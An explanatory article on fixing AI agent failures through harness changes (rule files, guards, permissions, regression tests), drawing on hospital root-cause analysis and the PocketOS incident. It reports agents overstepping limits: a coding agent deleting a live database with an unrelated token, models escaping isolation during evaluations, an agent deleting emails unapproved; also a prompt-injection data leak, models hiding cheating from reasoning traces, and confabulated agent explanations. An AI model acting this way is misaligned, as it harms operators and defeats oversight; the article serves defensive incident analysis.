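# Turning a single agent incident into a durable fix without retraining the model

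## What does it take to fix an agent's failure after one occurrence?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, calling tools that read or change its surroundings. It may search a company's documents, edit files, run commands or issue refunds. Its operators, the people who run it, usually deploy a model that someone else has trained, and ordinary use does not change that model. After an incident, meaning one occasion of harm or failure that someone wants never repeated, the same model will meet the same kind of task again and be just as likely to fail unless someone changes something around it.

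In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) called this work "harness engineering", a name that has stuck. He described it as taking the time, whenever an agent makes a mistake, to build a solution so that the agent never makes that mistake again. The kinds of fix differ a good deal in how close they come to preventing every repeat.

*FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, describes an agent that had to recover data from a damaged SQLite database. The most recent changes were in a separate log file. The agent opened the only copy of the database before copying the log, and opening the database altered the evidence the agent was supposed to recover.

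### How an agent works, and why it does not learn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final message.

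The model in the database example therefore only produced text requesting a command. Other software ran the command, so the model never touched the file itself. Some of the most dependable fixes take effect after the request and before the command runs.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) that one call can hold, input and output together. Codex sends the whole conversation with every call, and that text is the model's only source of information about the current session. When a session outgrows the window, Codex compacts it by replacing the conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, warns users that compaction can lose important details.

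Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. The term covers everything around the model that the operator controls: prompts, rule files, memory, tools, permissions and checks. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide it into eight components:

- the planning of steps;
- context and memory;
- the tools;
- standing instructions;
- the sandbox, a boundary around the files, networks and processes that the agent's code can reach;
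- the permissions that apply inside that boundary;
- checks and logs;
- the machinery for retries and timeouts.

An operator can change all eight without retraining the model, because they don't include the weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to a given text.

Such changes can have large effects. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, so the exact ratio is unreliable. A comparison on 169 tasks provides stronger evidence. With the model unchanged, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness can also affect harmful behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal security evaluations and compromised outside systems. In a test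 that OpenAI built afterwards, running the models in the production harness with its system prompt could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold.

The harness is also why an agent doesn't retain what it learns by default. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point out that an agent that works through a difficult request today starts from scratch when the request comes back tomorrow, because its weights stay fixed. Updating the weights is possible, but it requires training infrastructure, risks "catastrophic forgetting" (new training overwriting old abilities), and calls for a new round of evaluation each time.

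According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window. An agent that has just damaged a database may well explain its error clearly and promise to copy the files first next time, but the harness discards the context containing that promise when the session ends. The lesson affects the next session only if a person or program has saved it where the harness will load it.

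### Where a fix can go

There are seven places to put one. For the spoiled database they might look like this:

- A prompt patch adds an instruction to the system prompt or to a rule file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads at the start of a session: "copy a damaged database and its log before opening either."
- A timed reminder puts that instruction into the context only when the agent reaches the risky point, just before it opens the file.
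- A memory entry stores the lesson outside the model, and a later session retrieves it when the task looks relevant.
- A guard inspects each proposed action before the harness runs it, and refuses to open the database until a copy exists.
- Permissions settle in advance which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which never run, so that the agent might have the right to read the original file but not to alter it.
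- A regression case rebuilds the incident as a test, which the operator runs again after every change to the model or the harness.
- New weights, from further training on cases of this kind, make the model more inclined to copy first even when nothing in the context mentions it.

Prompt patches, reminders and memory entries are all text in the context, and the model may or may not act on them. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that rule files are "context, not enforced configuration" and that to block an action regardless of what the model decides, they should use a hook, a script that the harness runs at a set point in its cycle. The harness also enforces guards and permissions, so it will not run a forbidden command however many times the model requests it.

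Retraining alters the model itself, but like advice, it only changes what the model tends to do. A retrained model can still request the harmful command, and a harness without a guard will still run it. Some guards are a mixed case because they rely on a second model's judgement, which the acting model cannot overrule but which can be wrong.

Enforcement isn't always the better choice, because a coded guard covers only the actions its author thought of. The model interprets the rule file, so a sentence there can also apply to situations nobody listed.

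In practice, most people write an instruction rather than a hook. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar et al., 2026) examined 2,853 GitHub repositories that configure at least one AI coding tool. Depending on the tool, between 61.5% and 100% of them had a rule file, and often they had nothing else. For every tool with enough repositories to judge, at most 20% had hooks. The true share is probably higher, because the study counted only files stored with the code and so missed hooks in personal or company-wide settings.

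A regression case detects the failure in a copy of the agent's environment, but it doesn't instruct the agent or block its actions. The operator can use the result to hold back a faulty release, but the agent already running behaves as before. *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, distinguishes "guides", which steer an agent before it acts, from "sensors", which observe it afterwards. Sensors are needed to find out whether the guides work, but an agent with sensors alone keeps repeating its mistakes.

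### What one failure reveals about the failure rate

It is hard to draw conclusions from a single run, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs to repair. A model's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Part of this variation comes from sampling. The model draws each token from a range of probable ones, and a different word early on can lead to different commands and a different outcome. Scores still varied with the "temperature" set to zero, which should remove that randomness. The paper also lists tool behaviour and chance differences in timing as possible causes.

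Results on single tasks vary much more between runs than an overall score, which may shift by only a few points. Agarwal and Jain ran three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models twice on each of 87 command-line tasks without changing anything between attempts, and each model passed 16 to 19 tasks on one attempt but failed them on the other. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which repeated 50 tasks five times, 24 tasks passed at least once, but only 12 of those passed every time. The variation was very uneven, with the median task barely changing between repeats and some others changing a lot, so an operator cannot assume either that a given failure was a fluke or that it will happen every time.

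*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) assumes that a given agent has a fixed but unknown probability p of succeeding at each task, and treats each run as a random draw, like one toss of a biased coin. After N runs, the natural estimate of p is the number of successes divided by N, and the variance of that estimate is p(1 − p)/N. After one run, the estimate can only be 0% or 100%.

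An incident is a single run that came to notice because it failed, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails. An agent that fails at a task once in a hundred runs will fail about ten times in a thousand. The operator hears about the first of those failures but not about the 990 or so successful runs, and would get the same report if the agent failed nine times in ten.

It is also hard to tell from one run whether a repair worked. Suppose the agent damages the database in one run out of ten. If somebody adds a line to the rule file and the next run succeeds, the line may have made no difference, because nine runs in ten would have succeeded without it. The rarer the failure, the more runs it takes to test the repair.

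Researchers have a measure for this kind of dependability. Pass^k (read "pass to the power k") is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out,

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of succeeding ten times in a row. At 99% per attempt, the chance of a hundred straight successes is about 37%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it approaches 100% as k grows. It is a suitable measure for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but not for an agent that could damage the only copy of something.

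The gap between succeeding at a task once and succeeding every time can be wide in current models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts, and on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, and on all 20 for 17.6% of tasks.

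If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row (0.665^20 is about 0.03%). The actual figure is much higher because the model is dependable on nearly half of the tasks and its failures are concentrated in the rest. An average score is therefore a poor guide to the task behind a particular incident, so that task needs its own repeated runs.

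### Judging a fix

Three measures cover most of what an operator wants to know about a fix.

The obvious test of a fix is whether the same kind of failure happens again. Replay measures this directly by running the task that led to the incident in a copy of its original environment, with and without the fix, enough times to compare the failure rates. Much of the everyday evidence is looser. Hashimoto, for example, writes that each line in the rule file of his project Ghostty responds to some bad behaviour by an agent, and that the file "almost completely resolved them all." He is an experienced developer, but he is reporting on one project and gives no counts.

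A fix can score perfectly on a replay of the original incident and still leave the operator exposed to similar failures. For example, a rule that names SQLite may do nothing for a different database system, or for an agent that runs a repair tool on the only image of a failing disk. This matters because the next incident will seldom be an exact copy of the last.

A fix can also have side effects. A guard that refused every database command would stop the incident from recurring but make the agent useless for the job. To catch this, an operator needs near-negative cases, which are harmless tasks that resemble the incident and that the fix should leave alone, such as a routine query on a healthy database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, and describes teams stuck in a loop in which "fixing one failure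 creates others." Side effects also include extra cost, delay and less reliable adherence to existing rules. Anthropic advises keeping a rule file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less well, so a new line can make the model follow the old ones less reliably.

A correction that a user types into the chat lasts for the session at most, and compaction may remove it sooner. Rule files, stored memories, guards and permissions carry over between sessions because the harness loads or applies them each time.

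A model upgrade is a harder test because the operator wrote the text for one model's habits, which the next model may not share. Claude Code now has a command that searches rule files for, among other things, instructions written for older models. Text written for one model can still help another, though. Tablan and colleagues, whose company develops the memory system they tested, gave each of two models the lessons the other had accumulated on simulated banking tasks. Compared with working without memory, success rose by 22 percentage points for Mistral Large and by about 7 for Claude Sonnet 5. Those lessons were mostly about how to complete a task, and lessons about what to avoid may transfer differently.

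A guard in code keeps working after a model upgrade because it checks the command, regardless of which model produced it. However, a new model may cause the same damage with a command the guard doesn't check. A fix in the weights lasts only as long as those weights are in use, so someone has to repeat the training when the operator switches to a model that lacks it.

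## What should a review find out before anyone writes a fix?

A review should establish what the agent did wrong, what made the action possible, why it looked reasonable at the time, and why it did so much damage. The first is the easiest to write down. For the damaged database, it would be "the agent opened the file before copying the log," and the only fix that suggests is telling the agent not to do it again. The other answers often point to other places for a fix.

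Hospitals and software companies have long experience of reviewing incidents. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them to investigate the most serious events, and researchers have studied the results of those investigations.

### Timelines, causes and blame

Software engineers call the written record of a review a postmortem. According to *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large online services running, a postmortem describes the incident, its impact, what people did to limit the damage, the causes and the follow-up actions. Google's teams agree beforehand on which events require one, and any data loss is a common trigger.

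Hospitals call this kind of review root cause analysis. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a US guideline, adds a second A for "action" because analysis alone doesn't prevent harm. It recommends that a team of four to six people start within 72 hours and finish within 45 days. The team builds a timeline, marks the gaps in it and interviews the people involved. Then it compares what happened with what should have happened and looks for the reason for each difference.

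An incident usually has more than one cause. The panel behind the guideline dislikes the term "root cause" because it implies a single cause. Kwok, Mah and Pang reviewed 214 reports from public hospitals in Hong Kong and counted 504 root causes, about 2.4 per report.

In a later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, Google describes an outage with several causes. An automated process for retiring one rack of servers failed after erasing their disks, and engineers ran it again to find the fault. The list of machines to erase was now empty, because the first run had already erased them, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. Correcting the bug would have prevented an exact repeat, but one command could still have reached every server at once. Google's example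 of a good follow-up action is therefore to forbid any single operation from crossing the boundaries between groups of servers.

Both traditions avoid blame because people who expect punishment hold back information. The guideline also rules out "human error" as a root cause. If a well-trained nurse makes a mistake in ordinary working conditions, another nurse can make it too, and retraining the first one doesn't prevent that. "The model made a mistake" is equally unhelpful as a root cause. Avoiding blame still matters when an agent made the mistake, because the review depends on what the people who chose its permissions or turned off an approval step are willing to say, and they have jobs to lose.

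Google wants everyone involved in the incident to help write the review. Under the guideline, they stay off the review team and the team interviews them, partly because they might steer the team away from their own role. The guideline's approach seems safer for agents, because a reviewer can ask the agent for its version of events without letting it write the findings.

Each follow-up action needs a measure and one named owner, with a deadline and the authority to carry it out. The guideline distinguishes process measures, which show whether someone carried out the action, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. For a staff hand-hygiene campaign, the process measure might be 95% compliance over 100 observed patient encounters, and the outcome measure might be a 20% fall in infections. For an agent, the process measure might be that the harness loads the new rule in every session,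 and operators can easily stop there without checking an outcome measure such as a lower failure rate on replay.

### Which actions count as strong

The guideline ranks possible fixes in an "action hierarchy", which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from an older ranking used in workplace safety. It sorts them by how far they depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

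- Stronger actions change the design of equipment or a process. They include forcing functions, which make the wrong action impossible, such as a drip tube whose connector physically cannot fit another machine.
- Intermediate actions help people get it right. Examples are checklists, software alerts about dangerous drug combinations, and a second nurse who calculates a dose independently.
- Weaker actions are training, new policies, warning labels and simple double checks.

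Every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Weaker actions are often necessary and can help until a better fix is ready, but the National Patient Safety Foundation considers them unlikely to be enough on their own.

The closest equivalent for an agent is how much a fix depends on the model acting on text. By that standard, a prompt patch is equivalent to a new policy and belongs near the bottom of the hierarchy, while removing the agent's access to a file belongs near the top. Code doesn't automatically rank high, because the hierarchy puts most software changes in the middle, and a program that only displays a warning still leaves the decision to whoever reads it.

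The ranking comes from decades of safety engineering with people, and models differ from people in ways that could change the order. A nurse may forget last year's training course, whereas the harness loads the rule file into the model's context at every session, though the model can still fail to follow it. Measuring how often that happens requires experiments on agents, so the ranking is only a reasonable first guess for them.

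### Do reviews prevent repeats?

Hospitals often choose weak actions. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) read 302 analyses that one 750-bed US teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed any change. Those 106 contained 499 proposals, an average of 4.7 each (the paper's abstract gives 731, which doesn't fit that average). The most common type was training (20%), followed by process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%).

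In one case, a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The reviewers decided that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective as written, blamed human error, and proposed to "re-emphasise policy and procedures" at staff meetings. The hospital analysed every case of an object left inside a patient, but such cases recurred throughout the eight years. An operator who responds to a broken rule by repeating it in capital letters is doing much the same thing as those reviewers.

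In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) examined all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious events in the public health services of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. Using the Veterans Affairs criteria, they classed 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak.

Neither study shows that stronger actions would have prevented the repeats. Kellogg and colleagues offer weak actions as the explanation, but they had no comparison group, and a hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year would probably see some repeats even after a good fix. Hibbert and colleagues graded what reviewers recommended but did not measure what happened afterwards. The studies do show that a hospital can investigate diligently for years and mostly produce fixes that safety engineers expect to fail.

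After Google's disk-erasing outage, engineers spent several weeks adding checks to the automation, including changes that made it safe to run twice. Three years after the outage, a similar fault took a number of the same type of servers out of service. Google credits the actions from the first review with making the second incident much smaller and slower to spread. This is one case, reported by the company that did the work, but it shows that a fix can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent a repeat.

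Critics doubt the review method as well as the choice of actions, and one of their concerns is hindsight. A reviewer who knows that the patient died can easily see which warning mattered, but the staff at the time had many signals and no reason to pick that one. Comparing events with what "should have happened" makes this worse, because knowing the outcome shapes the reviewer's idea of what should have happened.

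Reviewers are also drawn to convenient causes. If they find that somebody forgot something, they can close the case with a reminder. Kellogg and colleagues complain that many analyses merely observe that humans are imperfect, which doesn't explain why a particular incident happened. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) object to the search for a single root cause and to the "five whys", in which the reviewer asks why something happened, then asks why of each answer. The technique follows one chain of causes and tends to miss the others.

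*Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a newsletter from Patient Safety Solutions, replied to Peerally and colleagues point by point. It agreed that their complaint about the five whys was probably legitimate, and added that some organisations seem to care more about completing documents than finding solutions. In a second reply, in 2017, Patient Safety Solutions still called root cause analysis probably the most important learning tool for an organisation with a good safety culture. These positions are compatible, because the critics mostly describe reviews done badly and the defenders mostly describe what a good one can do. But nobody in this exchange has a controlled comparison of hospitals with and without reviews.

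An operator who has kept the right records can test whether a missing label caused an agent's error by running the same task 50 times with the label and 50 times without it. This helps guard against hindsight, because if the label makes no difference to the failure rate, the reviewer's explanation was wrong. Hospitals can't run this test, since they can't treat the same patient again.

### What an agent review needs in addition

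*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still "nascent" in AI safety and points out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt the approach used in hospitals and aviation to agents, and sort contributing factors into three groups.

System factors, such as the model's training, the system prompt and the software around the model, stay the same from one use to the next. It can be hard even for the developer to tell which ones caused a problem. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

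Contextual factors are features of the particular incident, such as an unclear request, a tool with more access than the task requires, or a web page containing malicious instructions.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with all this. It may have overlooked something (observation), misread its significance (understanding), chosen a bad course of action (decision-making) or carried out a good one badly (execution). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws visible in the agent's behaviour, without assuming it has anything like a human mind.

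The distinctions matter because they lead to different fixes. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but would do little for the second, which requires a safeguard that stops the data from leaving regardless of what the model does.

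To settle such questions, a reviewer needs records that an ordinary bug report leaves out:

- everything the model received, including the system prompt, rule files, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results, as they stood at the time;
- everything it produced, including tool calls and any reasoning traces, with timestamps;
- the exact versions of the model and the harness, recent changes to either, and settings such as temperature;
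- what each tool could do, which credentials the agent used and how it obtained them, and the state of the affected system before and after.

The first three also make replay possible. Without the exact prompt and version, the operator would be testing a different agent.

These records can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, under agreements with some customers, kept nothing. A review that takes the full 45 days could still be under way when the records are deleted. An operator who controls the harness can save a separate copy, but the logs often contain personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting reports and sharing the fuller record with investigators only on request.

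### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Many models write a reasoning trace, or working text, before they answer or call a tool. The trace can be very useful to a reviewer. If it contains "this volume belongs to the test system" and the volume did not, the reviewer has found a likely misunderstanding that was recorded before the damage. But Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace does not always reflect the process that produced the action. They also cite an experiment in which training that penalised models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide such behaviour, so a trace with no sign of cheating may only mean that the model has learned to leave it out.

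An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker evidence. When someone asks the agent why it deleted a file, the model generates a new answer from the text in its context. It can report which commands it requested because they are in that text. But the text doesn't include the computation that led to those requests, so the model generates a plausible motive, as it would complete any other text. The question can also shape the answer, so an angry user who asks which rules the agent broke is likely to get a list of broken rules.

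The agent's explanation, unlike an apology, can still suggest hypotheses to test. For example, if the agent attributes the deletion to a missing label, the operator can add the label and replay the task.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. Two people close to the event wrote about it: the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and an employee of the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on most of the sequence:

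1. On Friday 24 April, a date that AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to solve this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
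3. It looked for an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the live volume without asking for confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups vanished too, and the newest copy that Crane could find was three months old.
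6. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile rental customers were arriving to collect cars for which there was no booking, and Crane spent Saturday reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.
7. Railway later recovered the database. By 30 April, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, could report that both companies considered the data restored.

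**The instructions.** Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules. Afterwards he asked it why it had acted as it did, and he published its reply as a confession to breaking them. The reply refers to two rules. One is an emphatic order never to guess, which was too general to identify the moment when it applied. The other forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so on a literal reading the agent didn't break that rule. A reviewer who took the confession at face value would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear prohibition, and might then write the same prohibition again.

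According to the same reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging system. That may well be right, and if so, this was an error of understanding. The model could equally have composed the explanation afterwards. The reasoning trace from before the deletion might help show which happened, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published it.

They also don't say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before it ran commands. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop destructive actions. A review would need to find out whether any were on, and whether they could detect a deletion inside what looked like an ordinary web request.

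The two accounts conflict over the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits and are all "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offers tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works. He mentions limits on which operations a token can perform only for outside apps that a user has authorised. A token for managing the live site's domains might therefore have been able to delete the live site's data even at the narrowest setting.

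Crane blames Railway for storing backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." According to Abdelwahab, the deletion request cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway kept separate disaster copies offsite. The recovery suggests that a usable copy existed. But for 30 hours neither the customer nor, apparently, Railway's support staff could rely on it, and a backup plan should also cover that kind of delay.

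A review should find out whether an earlier incident had exposed the same hazard. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). An employee explained that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Deletions through the API, which programs and agents use, were immediate and permanent. That customer suffered a real loss, but for everyone else the incident was a close call that revealed the hazard. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends reviewing close calls because it estimates that they occur 10 to 300 times as often as the harm they foreshadow.

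### Candidate fixes, ranked

PocketOS could have put a fix in any of the seven places. The table gives one candidate for each, with the nearest category in the hospital hierarchy. The matches are judgement calls, since the hierarchy was written with people in mind.

| Place | Candidate fix | Nearest category | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give the agent a token that works only in staging, and keep live credentials out of every file it can read | Forcing function | Stronger |
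| Guard | Block any request to delete a volume until a person has typed the volume's name | Forcing function if the agent has no way around it, otherwise a software change | Stronger or intermediate |
| Timed reminder | Just before a deletion, ask the agent to check which environment uses the volume and who requested the deletion | Checklist | Intermediate at best |
| New weights | Train the model to stop and ask when a credential fails | Training, possibly with simulated practice | Weaker or intermediate |
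| Prompt patch | Add a rule against deleting storage, or using credentials from unrelated files, without permission | New policy | Weaker |
| Memory entry | Store an account of the incident, to retrieve when a task involves credentials or volumes | Training | Weaker |
| Regression case | Rebuild the staging task with a stray token and a dummy live volume, and count the deletions | Outcome measure | Not ranked, as it prevents nothing by itself |

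Retraining the model is the fix whose ranking is least certain. The guideline rates staff training as a weak fix because staff leave and forget, but a retrained model applies what it has learned in every session, and an operator can run thousands of copies of it. Retraining still ranks below permissions and guards because the model can still request the deletion.

The quickest fixes can be made first, even if they aren't the strongest. PocketOS could have added the rule in a minute and revoked the token in five, while a reliable guard might have taken days. A complete entry in the review would name the person responsible for replacing the token and give a due date. It would also include a process measure, such as whether a search of every file the agent can read finds no live credentials, and an outcome measure, such as the number of deletion requests that reach the dummy volume in repeated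 replays.

Some of the most useful changes were outside the harness, and only Railway could make them. It extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also promises to revisit how users choose a token's scope. In a forum thread on the incident, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what Railway would change, and others called for keys with narrower permissions.

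The recovery period makes a deletion reversible, whichever agent, person or script requested it, though it does not make an agent any less likely to request one. This broad coverage is valuable because similar failures can have other causes. Another forum post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* by johanstivenrengifo, reports that Railway's own built-in agent deleted a database and the disk that held its data after being asked to look into a connection error. This is one user's account, with no reply from the company, but if it is accurate, no token left in a stray file was involved. Replacing PocketOS's token would not have helped that user, but a recovery period covering that agent's deletions would have given them two days to get the disk back.

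Even this fix had a side effect. Deleted volumes now stay visible until the 48 hours are up. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon thought the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. Railway's reply cleared this up. An agent that lists the volumes after deleting one could make the same mistake, so the near-negative cases for this incident should include a harmless, authorised deletion.

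## Does adding an instruction to the prompt stop the failure?

Adding an instruction usually makes a failure less likely, but in most experiments models still break such instructions some of the time. That may be good enough when the failure is badly formatted code, but when an agent can delete a company's live database, the operator needs a failure rate close to zero.

### How a prompt patch acts

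Adding an instruction such as "never delete a storage volume without permission" to the prompt makes the model less likely to request a deletion but doesn't rule it out. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text in its context, which includes the new instruction, the rest of the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request and every tool result so far.

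The rest of the context also affects how likely the model is to repeat the failure. An error that a deletion would clear, or a user's message that customers are waiting, can outweigh the new instruction. When two instructions conflict, no fixed order of priority determines which one the model follows. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude may follow either when a user's personal rules conflict with a project's rules.

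*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on conflicts between instructions in different places. On average, system prompts, project rule files and user requests tied for highest priority, followed by tool descriptions and then descriptions of skills (reusable instructions for a particular kind of job). The test used only four invented conflicts, and just six of the nine models matched this order exactly. Still, the results give an operator little reason to expect a line in the system prompt to override a user's request.

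An instruction can also disappear from the context when the harness compacts a long session into a shorter version. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that she had told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction and started deleting emails.

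Rule files survive compaction better than chat messages, but their rules may still not reach the agent. In Claude Code, a rule file in a subfolder loads only when the agent works on files there. If such a file exceeds 40,000 characters (the limit for a 200,000-token context window), Claude receives only the beginning and a note to read the rest. People tend to add new rules at the end, so a new rule may be in the part left out. When a prompt patch fails, the first step is to check whether the saved prompt from that run contained the added line.

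Developers very often respond to an agent's error by adding an instruction to the prompt. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, surveyed 99 developers who write rules for AI coding tools, and 78% said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors. They typically added a prohibition and left the existing rules unchanged. Companies that build models do this too, as when OpenAI told its coding agent not to mention goblins.

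In the change history of 83 open-source projects, however, the most common reasons for changing a rule were to add new context (29%) and to fill in detail (26%). Developers may remember corrections better than routine updates, or they may not record in the project's history that a new line came from a mistake.

### How often models follow a rule

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) measured compliance with a very simple rule. A rule file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to none of 524 functions. With it, 60% to 68% of functions had the comment, depending on how McMillan arranged the file.

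The instruction had a large effect, since all of that compliance came from it. But the model still left out the comment about a third of the time, and the rule was too simple for misunderstanding to explain this. Claude Opus 4.7 complied in 82% of functions, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so the improvement may not all come from the model.

Compliance also depended on the task. It was 84% when the agent built a button and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that complied 75% of the time at the start would comply about 63% of the time ten functions later. The actual decline was less regular, and much of it came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed this decline during the analysis and had not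 planned to test for it, so it needs replication.

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of rules. They gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules, and checked each rule separately. The models followed between 72% and 86% of the rules that applied. Some of that was coincidence, because a model may do what a rule asks without having read it. The researchers therefore ran tasks with the rule removed to find which rules went against a model's usual behaviour. Every model followed a smaller share of those rules, between 66% and 79%.

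The lower range is the relevant one after an incident, because the agent's usual behaviour often caused it. The exact percentages are uncertain, because another language model made or helped to make 87% of the judgements, and it agreed with a different judge only 62% of the time. Among the rules that code alone could check, the gap between all rules and those that opposed the default was wider, at 13 points rather than 6.

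The kind of rule also matters. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares the behaviour of a chatbot for guided reflection with its system prompt. The chatbot's behaviour changed in line with rules about countable things, such as reply length, but rules about manner worked less well. When the prompt mildly cautioned it against being too agreeable, the chatbot offered validation in 84% of its turns. The figure was 52% under a later version with firmer wording, but the users were different people, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

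This is a reason to doubt general rules like PocketOS's order never to guess. An instruction such as "Before any deletion, list the environments that use the volume" at least specifies when to act and an action someone can check.

Rules that require the agent to give up on its task may be the hardest to get it to follow. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on rules that open-source communities set for AI-written contributions. Without extra steering, the agents sometimes disclosed that they were AI or carried out a required check, but none ever obeyed a rule to withhold the contribution or to leave a step to a human. The groups were small, with as few as nine runs per agent for the rule about leaving a step to a human. Many rules written after an incident also tell the agent to stop and ask when carrying on would finish the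 job.

### Does the same failure come back?

Compliance with rules in general is only indirect evidence about recurrence. Few studies have followed particular failures after someone wrote a rule against them.

The most favourable result comes from *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), which describes a team that turned its agents' errors into rules. In 11 recorded sessions after the team added the rules, none of the forbidden errors recurred. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even without a rule, an error that occurs in one session out of ten would be absent from 11 sessions about 31% of the time (0.9^11). The team also found that the agents followed specific rules more reliably than general guidance.

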